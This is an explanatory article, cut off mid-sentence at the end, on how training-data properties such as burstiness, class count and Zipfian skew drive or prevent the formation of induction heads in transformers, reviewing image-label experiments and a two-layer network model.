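# How training data drive or prevent the formation of induction heads

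## What induction heads are and why data might decide whether they form

An induction head is a small component that copies patterns from earlier in a text. It is found in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If a token A (a word or piece of a word) is followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered and named these heads in very small models at the AI company Anthropic (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021), and researchers have since found them in transformers of many sizes. Induction heads form during training rather than being programmed in. They usually appear early and rather suddenly, but on some training data they do not form at all. To find out which properties of the data make the difference, researchers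 have studied artificial token sequences, image-labelling tasks and language models trained on deliberately altered text.

### A circuit of two heads

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. This reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 nats when it is one half, and 4.6 nats when it is 0.01.

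Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only the token at that position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the results into attention, a set of shares that sum to 1. It then copies information from the positions with large shares into the current one. Most transformers also have MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

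*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". If each word is one token, copying would continue the text with "sat". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and records that token at the current position. The vector at "sat" then holds its own token and a record that "cat" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "cat" that looks for positions preceded by "cat", and only the key at "sat" matches. The head therefore attends to "sat" and raises its probability as the next token. If the text does continue with "sat", the same two steps predict "on", and likewise for the rest of the sentence.

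The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues showed that induction heads in their models follow it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token.

A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this. A head in the first layer computes its attention between two positions from the tokens at those positions alone, and the vector at "sat" contains no information about "cat" until an earlier head adds it. One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. A head attends back to a token that, based on training statistics, plausibly follows the current one, and repeats it. Ten of the twelve heads in the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed were copying to a significant degree. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in the language model GPT-2 of a second version of the circuit,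 which also needs heads in two layers. In this version, the earlier head finds the first "cat" and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### Scoring heads and scoring models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. It must show prefix matching, which means that it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and copying, which means that its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures the first property. In the form that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use, a random sequence of n tokens fills positions 1 to n and its repeat fills positions n + 1 to 2n. The score of head h is

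$$\mathrm{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_h(i,\; i-n+1)$$

where α_h(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives, at position i, to position j. The token at position i first appeared at i − n, so i − n + 1 is the place just after it. Aoyama and colleagues set n to 50 wherever the model's context is long enough.

A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score a little over 0.01. Real induction heads score far higher than that. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models. Any cutoff for what counts as an induction head is a convention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, counts every head scoring above 0.3 as one.

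The second measure, the in-context learning score, applies to the whole model. In-context learning (ICL) is the use of information in the current input to make predictions, without changing the weights. Its broadest sign is that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near the start. Olsson and colleagues define the score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative when context helps the model, though they usually report the size of the drop. A drop of 0.4 nats means that, on (geometric) average, the model gives the correct token at position 500 about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct token at position 50. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but they found that other choices did not change their conclusions.

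### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed training snapshots of 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. This change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and more than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared within that window. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

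Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Because coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports interventions. One changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the preceding position, giving the model information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the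 evidence is still correlational. It comes from only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model, and the paper notes that other mechanisms that need several heads in sequence might form at the same time.

These experiments say little about data. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same tokens in the same order. A second dataset, of internet books only, produced the same change, but books are ordinary prose too, with as many recurring names and phrases as one could wish. Without a dataset poor in repetition, the study could show that ordinary text is enough for induction heads and could not show what in the text they depend on. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, offered a guess in a comment published with the paper. On synthetic data Lieberum had found induction easy to learn with contexts of only four tokens, and suspected that the deciding factor was how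 useful induction is on the dataset in question. (Later work ties the timing of the change, at least, largely to batch size and context length.)

### Learning from the context and learning in the weights

The alternative to in-context learning is in-weights learning (IWL), in which a model predicts from associations stored in its weights during training. For example, a model that has learned that "Obama" often follows "Barack" can predict "Obama" after "Barack" even if neither name has appeared earlier in the text. If "Barack Obama" did appear earlier, in-context and in-weights learning both predict "Obama", so the prediction alone cannot show which one the model used.

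Distinguishing in-context learning from in-weights learning takes special tests. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used one test for each, on models that had learned to label images of handwritten characters. The in-context test uses characters from unfamiliar classes and assigns their labels at random for each sequence, so labels stored in the weights don't help. In the in-weights test, the model must label a character from a familiar class that is missing from the context.

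Passing the first test, even cleanly, does not show that the model contains an induction head. A few-shot test, in which the input holds a handful of worked examples, measures behaviour, while the prefix-matching score measures where one head attends. The two do not always match. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, transformers with a separate built-in copying mechanism repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, although they had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Across the eight open models in *Reading Without a Reader*, a higher top prefix-matching score came with a larger gain from context, but the correlation (0.57) was not significant, which is unsurprising with so few models. In three of the eight, disabling the single best induction head harmed copying significantly more than disabling random heads, and disabling the MLP block in the same layer did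 comparable or greater harm.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences when all their induction heads were removed, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. So induction heads clearly matter for copying-like tasks. Whether they are also responsible for few-shot learning in general is in dispute, and some later work credits a different kind of head. Few-shot accuracy is therefore indirect evidence about how training data affect induction heads, and weaker evidence than a score measured on the heads themselves.

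### What a copy is worth

Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so the data should influence whether induction heads form by determining how much copying can lower it. Suppose "A B" has occurred earlier in the text, A has just appeared again, and the next token is again B. If the model already gives B a probability of 0.8 without copying, a head that raises it to 0.9 lowers the loss on that token by ln(0.9/0.8), about 0.12 nats. If the model gives B only 0.01 without copying, raising it to 0.9 lowers the loss by ln(0.9/0.01), about 4.5 nats, which is nearly forty times as much.

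Copying can also cost. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on "Dursley" after "Mrs" where the weights had given it 0.01, and the next word is "Potter". The head has cut the probability of every other word about tenfold, and the model pays an extra 2.3 nats. A better-tuned head would lift B only to r, the fraction of cases in which B really does follow. If p is the probability that the weights give to B, and the other tokens shrink in proportion, the average saving per occasion is

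$$r\,\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\,\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$$

When p is 0.01, the saving is 3.8 nats if r is 0.9, but only 0.14 nats if r is 0.1. When p is 0.8 and r is 0.9, the saving is 0.04 nats. When r equals p, the earlier occurrence adds no information, so the saving is zero.

The saving per token of training text is the saving per occasion multiplied by how often such occasions arise. Aoyama and colleagues name the two quantities that are properties of the text. Bigram repetition frequency is the share of tokens at which some A recurs after an earlier "A B", and bigram repetition reliability is the share of those cases in which B follows again. Copying should therefore help when repeats are frequent and reliable and the weights do not already predict them.

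*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that in one training set of 41.7 billion tokens of ordinary text, a model could have predicted 13.2 billion tokens (31.7%) by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. That figure overstates the incentive to learn copying because it leaves out the copies that would have failed. Many of the successes must also be stock pairs like "of the", which a model can predict fairly well from its weights without copying. Words such as "the", "a", "San" and "New" recur often but take many different successors even within a single text, so they add much more to how frequently a model can try copying than to how reliably copying works.

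### Bursts and long tails in ordinary text

Two statistical habits of language bear on these quantities. The first is burstiness, the tendency of an item to recur in clusters instead of evenly. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured it in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism, a record of some 200 million words, by counting the words between one use of a word and the next. "Theory" and "also" were equally common there, each with an average gap of about 820 words. Their gaps were distributed quite differently. The authors fitted the probability that a gap exceeds τ words with a stretched exponential,

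$$F(\tau) = e^{-a\tau^{\beta}}$$

in which β = 1 corresponds to words scattered at random and smaller values to tighter clustering. "Also" came out at 0.85 and "theory" at 0.46. On these curves, the chance that a word returns within 200 words of its last use is about 28% for "also" and 54% for "theory", against 22% for a word scattered at random with the same average gap. A model that reads a few hundred words at a time would therefore meet repeats of "theory" far more often than its overall frequency suggests.

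Names and topic words are the burstiest. Among words with average gaps of 2,000 to 3,000, "design", "selection" and "Wilkins" clustered strongly, while "once", "instead" and "seem" were scattered almost at random. This burstiness is measured for single words, but an induction head needs repeated pairs, A followed by B. A cluster of "theory" repeats A without fixing the word that follows. A cluster of mentions of Mrs Dursley repeats both words of the pair, though "Mrs" predicts "Dursley" less reliably once the text also mentions Mrs Potter.

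The second habit is the skew of word frequencies. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) describes Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is now a rank and α is close to 1. The second most common word is then about half as frequent as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as frequent. A few words such as "the" and "a" make up much of any text, and a long tail of words like "accordion" and "ravioli" hardly ever occur. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly with α = 1, the ten most common words would account for about a quarter of all running text and the rarest 40,000 together for about 14%. Real text follows the law only approximately, and Piantadosi found systematic departures from the curve even among the most common words.

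The skew in word frequencies should both help and hinder the formation of induction heads. A model sees common words often enough to predict their usual successors from its weights, without copying. It learns little about what follows a rare word, so copying helps most there, but rare words by definition seldom come up. Burstiness may make up for that, since a text that mentions an accordion once will probably mention it again a few lines later. *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text* (Serrano, Flammini and Menczer, 2009) describes bursts of rare words within particular documents. Chan and colleagues built their hypothesis on the same point, that a rare item that clusters is disproportionately likely to occur several times within one context window.

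The calculations above estimate how much a finished induction circuit would reduce the loss, but a model may not learn a circuit even if it would help. Training has to assemble this one from two heads in different layers, and a standard induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head exists. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task with a simplified transformer. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, which a calculation of the loss saved per copy would not have predicted.

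## Image and label experiments on burstiness, rare classes and Zipfian skew

To find out which properties of ordinary prose matter for in-context learning, Chan and colleagues built artificial training data, instead of using text, so that they could change one property at a time. They saw language as lying between two kinds of training data. In ordinary supervised learning, items recur throughout training with the same labels, so a model can store the labels in its weights. In few-shot meta-training, items get new labels in every sequence, so only the context can supply the answer. Most words keep roughly the same meaning, as in supervised learning, but many are rare and appear in bursts, which makes a single text somewhat like a meta-training sequence. Chan and colleagues asked whether data with these properties would produce in-context learning when nothing in the training required it.

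### A task with two solutions

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Every character is a class, and its label is a whole number that stays the same throughout training. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model has to predict.

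In a "bursty" sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the most common label. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the context contains label 821 three times, label 216 three times, and labels 45 and 579 once each. If the query is another drawing of character 821, the model can either recall the label from its weights or match the query to the similar images in the context and copy the label that follows them. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images are drawn at random from the whole set. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context in only about one in 200 sequences, so copying is almost useless.

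Copying the label is a form of induction, with an image as A and its label as B. A previous-token head could record at each label which image came before it, and an induction head could then attend from the query image to the labels of similar images. The match can't be exact because no two people draw a character in exactly the same way.

A class never changes its label within a sequence, so copying from the right place always gives the correct label. In the earlier formula for the value of a copy, r is therefore 1 and the saving is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the weights already give to the correct label. The saving is 7.4 nats for an untrained model with 1,600 equally likely labels, and close to zero for a model that has memorised the character's label.

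The standard model was a transformer with 12 layers, eight heads per layer and about 830,000 parameters, tiny compared with language models. A small image-processing network, trained jointly with the transformer, turned each picture into a vector. Chan and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps and repeated each condition with three or five random seeds.

Chan and colleagues then gave the trained models the two tests described earlier. In the in-context test, the context contains four drawings each of two unfamiliar characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and the query is another drawing of one of them. The researchers compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/2. In the in-weights test, no class appears twice in a sequence, so the model has to recall the label from training, and guessing gives an accuracy of about 1/1,600.

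Both strategies give the same answer on a bursty sequence, so neither is more correct on the training data. The tests therefore measure which strategy a model tends to use after training, which is why Chan and colleagues describe a bias towards one or the other.

### How many sequences are bursty, and how bursty they are

In the first experiment, raising the proportion of bursty sequences increased accuracy on the in-context test and lowered it on the in-weights test. Some models also lost part of their in-context ability as training went on, while their in-weights accuracy kept improving. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) also reports that in-context ability rose and then declined during training on the same images, with every sequence bursty.

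The effect of burstiness has held up well in other hands. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained 13 kinds of network on the Omniglot task, in 1,512 runs. None of the 13 learned in context when no sequence was bursty, although every run reached almost perfect accuracy on its training data. How much burstiness a network needed depended on its design. With half the sequences bursty, a transformer built like the language model Llama 2 already showed a strong preference for the context, while one built like GPT-2 did so consistently only at 90%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how the two designs encode position. (Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, never rose above chance in Chan and colleagues' runs on the same kind of data, though Lee and colleagues later got in-context learning from the best of theirs,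 if not from the average one.)

In these experiments, a "bursty" sequence has the answer in its context and shows it three times. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, separated these two properties by keeping 90% of sequences solvable from the context while varying the number of repeats. Three examples of the query's class gave better in-context learning than one, but one was enough if it was an exact copy of the query image instead of a different drawing of the same character. They conclude that burstiness is not essential, which is true if burstiness means many repeats. Even with one example, though, the query's class appears twice, once in the context and once as the query. Nobody in this line of work has obtained in-context learning from sequences in which the context doesn't contain the answer.

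### More classes, each of them rarer

Burstiness alone was not enough for in-context learning, which also depended on the number of classes. When Chan and colleagues held the share of bursty sequences at 90% and raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. They then rotated and mirrored the characters, treating each character's eight versions as separate classes with their own labels. This raised the number of classes to 12,800, and in-context learning improved again.

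The last step is a little less clean than the one before, because some characters look the same after a rotation or a reflection. A plain circle, for instance, would look much the same in all eight versions but have eight different labels. A model can't memorise a single correct label for such a character, and that alone pushes it to use the context. Chan and colleagues point this out. The step from 100 to 1,600 classes doesn't have this problem and shows the same effect.

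In-weights learning weakens as the number of classes grows, and both the number of classes and the rarity of each one seem to matter. Going from 100 classes to 1,600 reduces each class from one image in 100 to one in 1,600, so the model sees each character fewer times. Chan and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models after equal numbers of exposures per class, and the model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorise them.

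All the classes in this experiment were equally common, so the result concerns a large set of uniformly rare classes, with no common ones. This is easy to miss because the phrase "many rare classes" also describes the long tail of a Zipfian distribution.

Bratulić and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 200 and 1,600 classes. They saw no in-context learning with 200, 400 or 600 classes. Above that, it improved as the number of classes rose, as in the original experiment. The threshold probably depends on details of the model and training.

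### Labels that change and drawings that vary

A word often has several meanings, but a text usually uses only one of them. Chan and colleagues imitated this by giving each character several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of each character's labels at random and kept it fixed throughout. The more labels a character could have, the better the models learned in context.

This manipulation breaks the tie between memorizing labels and copying them from context. If a character has two equally likely labels, a model that has memorized both can still give each a probability of only one half. On a bursty sequence, copying then lowers the loss by a further ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long training lasts. With m equally likely labels, the reduction is ln m. If labels were assigned at random for every sequence, the task would become few-shot meta-training, in which memorization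 is useless.

In a cruder version, Bratulić and colleagues replaced the label of the query's class with another class's label in 20% of sequences. In bursty sequences, they changed every appearance of that label to match. Models with 200, 400 and 600 classes, which had not learned in context before, now did. A large number of classes is therefore not strictly necessary if something else makes memory unreliable.

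In the last of these experiments, Chan and colleagues varied the images within each class. At one extreme, every appearance of a character was the same picture. In the middle conditions, they used a single picture but added fresh random noise to its pixels each time. At the other extreme, they used all 20 people's drawings. To their surprise, more variation led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Variation makes a character harder to recognise by either route, since a head that matches the query to the context must also do so across differences in handwriting, but it evidently hindered in-weights learning more.

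Repeating an image across training sequences and repeating it within one sequence can have opposite effects on in-context learning. Chan and colleagues got the least in-context learning when all the images of a character were identical, while Bratulić and colleagues got more of it by putting an identical image in the context. When each character has only one picture, that picture recurs in thousands of training sequences and is very easy to memorise. In the later study, the copy is confined to one sequence, and the next sequence may use another person's drawing. This makes matching within the sequence trivial but leaves the character as hard to memorise as before. Anyone claiming that repetition helps induction heads therefore has to specify which kind they mean.

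### Why a harder task favoured the context

In-context learning improved with more classes, more labels per character and more varied drawings, even though each made the training task harder. This seems to be because they mainly made memorising harder. A bursty context contains four different labels whether the dataset has 100 classes or 12,800, so a model that copies always chooses among four, while a model that memorises must store 128 times as many associations for the larger dataset. Adding more labels per character doesn't make copying harder either, because each character's label stays the same within a sequence.

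*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different first author named Chan) turns this idea into a mathematical model with two predictors and a gate. The in-weights predictor keeps a separate record for each possible input and does not use the context. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query, and so acts as a simplified induction head. For each input, the gate selects the predictor with the lower expected error on new data.

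Suppose that an input x has come up N_x times in training and that there are C possible labels. The expected loss of a good in-weights predictor then exceeds the best achievable loss by roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

With ten labels, this excess is about 1.04 nats after 10 sightings, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context predictor's error depends on how many context labels are wrong for the query and how sharply it distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones, so more sightings of x do not help it in the same way. If five of the eight labels are wrong, as in a bursty sequence, its loss stays above about 0.19 nats in the settings that Chan, Chen and colleagues use for illustration. Copying therefore has the lower loss while an input is new, and memory has the lower loss from somewhere past a hundred sightings.

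Rare classes stay on the favourable side of that crossing point for longer, which fits the experiments. The factor C − 1 also fits, because it implies that a network memorises more slowly when there are more labels, even if it has seen each class the same number of times, as the comparison of equal exposures found. The formula is a rough guide at best, because it treats all inputs as unrelated, while a real network can use what it learned from one drawing to recognise the next. The model also takes both predictors as given, so it explains which one a network should rely on but not how training builds an induction head.

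Cases where in-context learning did not appear support the same explanation. When Bratulić and colleagues started from an image network already trained on other pictures, memorising became quick and in-context learning did not appear. They also found that burstiness alone did not produce in-context learning on three photograph datasets, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 (objects and animals) and DTD (textures). These had between 37 and 91 training classes, few enough to memorise easily.

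Bratulić and colleagues, however, argue that the failure occurs because photographs of the same kind of object can look very different, which makes it hard for a head to learn to match them. Adding exact copies to the context produced in-context learning on all three collections and barely changed accuracy on the in-weights test. Since memorisation was no worse than before, the easier match must have made the difference. In-context learning therefore depends both on how hard it is to memorise and on how hard it is to find the right place to copy from.

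### What Zipfian skew did

In all the experiments so far, every class was equally common. The models tended to learn either in context or in their weights, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues wondered whether a skewed distribution would let a model do both too. It might store the common classes in its weights, while the many rare ones kept in-context learning useful.

They used the 12,800 classes, kept 90% of sequences bursty, and drew the classes from Zipfian distributions with different exponents α. An exponent of 0 gives equal frequencies, and larger values give more skew. They averaged each model's accuracy over the last 100,000 steps, and tested in-weights learning separately on the ten most common classes and on the rest. The table lists three of their exponents and the share of the data that the ten most common classes would make up at each.

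| Exponent α | Share of the ten commonest classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning, ten commonest classes | In-weights learning, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | high | none | chance |
| 1 | 29% | high | high | chance |
| 3 | 99.6% | lost | reduced | chance |

In-context learning weakened as skew increased. Models trained on data with no skew learned very well in context but lacked in-weights learning. A Zipf exponent of 1 was a "sweet spot" because the models memorized common classes while keeping most of their in-context learning. At an exponent of 3, even memory for common classes suffered, because three characters made up 97% of the data and the other seven of the ten common classes hardly ever appeared.

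Skew may be harmful because it makes the rare classes rarer and also reduces how much of the training they account for. At an exponent of 1, about nine tenths of the classes are rarer than they would be with equal frequencies, and together they supply only 23% of the data. At an exponent of 3, the model in effect has a handful of characters to learn, which is an easier memory task than the 100-class condition, where in-context learning was already weak. A shortage of repeats can't explain the harm, because at least 90% of sequences contained the answer at every exponent.

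The test may also cause part of the decline. It assigns the labels 0 and 1 to new characters, and in these experiments those were also the labels of the two most common classes. At an exponent of 3, they would be the correct answer to about 94% of training queries, with 0 eight times as frequent as 1. A model trained on such data could be biased towards 0 regardless of the context. Chan and colleagues mention that familiar labels make their test harder, but they don't estimate how much harder it gets as skew increases.

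Models trained at the sweet spot, an exponent of 1, did worse on the in-context test when Chan and colleagues let them choose among all the labels instead of comparing only 0 and 1, though they still did clearly better than chance. They often gave a label that was nowhere in the context. When they had to choose between the two labels in the context, they usually picked the right one. So these models could do both kinds of learning but didn't always use the kind the sequence required.

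Average accuracy on rare classes stayed at chance at every exponent, so there was no sign that models memorised them. But that average covers 12,790 classes, some much more common than others. Memorising the 100 most common of these would have raised the average by less than one percentage point, so models could have memorised a few classes just below the top ten.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues supports the claim that a moderate level of skew lets in-weights learning develop without destroying in-context learning. In their abstract, they also write that the two modes can "co-exist" in one model. Later papers often cite this work as evidence for a broader claim, that a Zipfian distribution gives rise to in-context learning. Bratulić and colleagues, for example, name burstiness and skewness as the two properties to which Chan and colleagues attributed it. Chan and colleagues contribute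 to the confusion elsewhere in the paper by describing their experiment with 100 to 1,600 equally common classes as support for the importance of a long tail.

A long tail may still matter in language. Chan and colleagues think the tail sustains in-context learning at an exponent of 1, which is plausible, but they write "presumably" and did not test it. One test would be to remove the tail and keep the common classes as they are. They compared the skewed distribution with 12,800 equally common classes, but words in a real language are never equally common, so it would be more useful to know what happens when a corpus has fewer rare words.

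### From labelled characters to induction heads in text

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not examine attention, so their results are only indirect evidence about induction heads. Their models did only slightly better when the in-context test used characters from training, which suggests that they had learned a general procedure rather than relying on familiar characters. A later replication in a two-layer network, where the induction head could be observed directly, is stronger evidence. Bratulić and colleagues also examined the attention in a small model with three layers and one head per layer. When the training sequences contained exact copies, they found a previous-token pattern in the first layer and attention from the query to the matching labels in the second. With ordinary bursty sequences, the model developed neither the pattern nor in-context learning.

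Using images also makes a difference, because the network has to learn to recognize different people's drawings of the same character. In text, the word "theory" is the same token each time it occurs, so a head can find its earlier occurrence by an exact match. If exact copies make induction easier to acquire, it should be easier to learn from text than from Omniglot, and the amount of burstiness these models needed may be a poor guide to how much a language model needs. Chan and colleagues list replacing images with symbols as future work.

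Their models were also trained on only one prediction per sequence, the query's label. A language model is trained to predict every token, including first mentions, which it can't copy from earlier text. In the character task, nine in ten predictions could be made by copying, compared with just under a third in ordinary text, the figure given earlier.

Chan and colleagues set the burstiness by hand. In every bursty sequence, two characters appeared three times each and two appeared once, every label came directly after its image, and the earlier label was always right. They set burstiness independently of frequency, so common characters were the subject of bursty sequences in proportion to their overall frequency and were no more likely than rare ones to be spread evenly. In real text, burstiness varies from word to word, copying what followed a word earlier often gives the wrong continuation,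 and repeats can be a few words or several pages apart. Because copying was perfectly reliable in every condition, these experiments cannot show how often it can fail before training stops favouring it.

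## The same data effects in a two-layer network

Reddy's *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2024) rebuilt the character task for a much smaller transformer to find out which heads do the copying. The transformer had two attention layers with one head each, just enough for one induction circuit, and random vectors replaced the drawings. The small network responded to most changes in the data as the large one had, and this time the induction head was visible.

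### Random vectors in place of drawings

Each class has a centre, a random vector of 63 numbers, and each item is that centre plus noise:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here μ_k is the centre of class k, η is a new random vector for each item, and ε sets the spread within the class. The dot product of two items is near 0 if they come from different classes and near 1/(1 + ε²) if they come from the same class. At the usual ε of 0.1, the same-class value is 0.99, so items in the same class are nearly identical. At an ε of 1, it would be 0.5.

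Each of the K classes is permanently assigned one of L labels. L is normally 32 and K is in the hundreds or thousands, so many classes share a label, whereas each Omniglot character had its own. A sequence contains N = 8 items, each followed by its label, and then a query item from one of the same classes. The burstiness B is the number of times each class in the context appears, so when B is 2, four classes appear twice each. Reddy could also mix in non-bursty sequences, in which each item's class is drawn independently, or use a Zipf exponent α to make some classes more common than others.

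The two attention layers have no MLP layers between them. After the second one, a three-layer classifier turns the vector at the query into a probability for each label. This classifier is large enough to memorise the label of every class without using the context. The in-context test uses new classes with labels picked at random from the usual set, and the in-weights test again leaves the query's class out of the context.

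### Where the small network agreed with the large one

More classes, more copies per context and more spread within each class all increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, as in the image experiments. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the network again learned both ways, but it memorized only the common classes. Reddy ran every condition with six random seeds.

Non-bursty sequences were the exception. The small network always ended up memorising if the training data contained any of them, while the 12-layer model of Chan and colleagues still learned in context when one sequence in ten was non-bursty. Reddy argues that memorisation can bring the loss to zero when some sequences lack the answer, but copying alone can't. This is also true of the larger model's image task, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself. The larger model had to memorise 1,600 labels instead of 32,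 which may have slowed memorisation enough for it to learn copying first.

Another of Reddy's experiments shows that non-bursty sequences do not rule out copying. Some training sequences consisted entirely of new classes with random labels, which a network cannot predict from memory. When the data mixed these with non-bursty sequences, a network had to both memorize labels and copy them from context to reach zero loss, and the small network learned to do both. Ordinary text is closer to this mixture than to the original task, because it contains first mentions, which can't be copied, and unfamiliar names, which can't be recalled from memory.

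### An induction head at the jump

To examine the change closely, Reddy kept new-class sequences in the training data (80% of it in one run) because they made the network quickly learn to copy. In-context accuracy rose slowly, then jumped to almost 100%. Before the jump, the first head spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens. After the jump, each label attended to the item just before it, and the query attended to the correct label. These two attention patterns make up an induction circuit, and they appeared together at the jump in all six runs.

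The slow rise before the jump came instead from the network learning to guess one of the eight labels in the context. This raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and lowers the loss from 3.5 to 2.1 nats, without the network having to match items.

Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a model that has only two adjustable numbers. One, written here as a, sets how strongly each token attends to the token before it. The other, m, sets how strongly the query attends to tokens whose predecessor resembles it. When B is 1, a simplified version of Reddy's equations gives the query's attention to the correct label as

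$$\frac{e^{ms}}{e^{ms}+2N}, \qquad s = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}$$

With eight pairs and m = 5, the correct label gets about 10% of the attention when a = 0, hardly more than the 6% it would get from an even spread, and 83% when a = 4. The loss falls so abruptly because strengthening either head does little until the other is partly formed, and then both improve quickly.

With the classifier attached, the two-number model reproduced the effects of K, B, ε and α. Its attention can only form an induction head and its classifier can memorise, so competition between the induction head and memorisation is enough to produce these effects. This links the image results to induction heads much more closely than accuracy scores could, though a 12-layer model might still copy in some other way.

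### Two solutions learned at different speeds

Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds until no loss is left. Memorisation is slower with more classes and more spread, as in the image task, while more copies per context speed up copying because each is another demonstration of what to copy. Whichever solution is learned first removes the loss, so the network stops learning the other.

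The gated model of Chan, Chen and colleagues relies on whichever predictor has the lower expected error. In Reddy's task, either solution could bring the loss to zero, so the outcome depends on which one the network learns faster. The same data can therefore lead to different results in networks that memorise at different speeds.

In the Zipfian case, one network can end up with both solutions. Common classes come up so often that the network memorises them before it has learned to copy. It still makes errors on the rare classes, and if these make up enough of the data, the remaining loss drives the formation of an induction head. Copying then works for every class, so the network stops memorising before it has memorised the rare ones.

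The remaining loss depends heavily on the exponent α. Suppose a network has memorised the 100 most common of 1,024 classes and guesses among 32 labels for the rest. When α = 0, all classes are equally frequent, so the other 924 make up 90% of the queries and the average loss is still 3.1 nats. When α = 1, they make up 31% of the queries and the loss is 1.1 nats. When α = 2, they make up about 0.5%, which leaves only 0.02 nats for copying to remove. Reddy gives this as the reason in-context learning disappears when α is well above 1.

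### A partial strategy that has to come first

The slow phase, in which the network merely guesses a label from the context, affected whether it found the in-context solution. Reddy removed this phase by setting both L and N to 8 and B to 1, so that every context contained every label exactly once. Guessing a label from the context was then no better than guessing any label. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four moved slowly towards a poorer one. Similarly, the full two-layer network learned to copy reliably when L was greater than N, but not when they were equal.

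This is surprising because learning to copy would still reduce the loss substantially in the second case. A perfect copy lowers the loss by 2.1 nats with eight equally likely labels, compared with 3.5 nats with 32. But copying is hard to start learning, because an induction head passes a label's vector to the classifier, and attending to the correct label doesn't help until the classifier has learned which output that vector stands for. Guessing from the context teaches the classifier this link, because raising the probability of any label present there reduces the loss.

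If u is the strength of the link, Reddy's simplified equations give the slope of the loss at the start of training as

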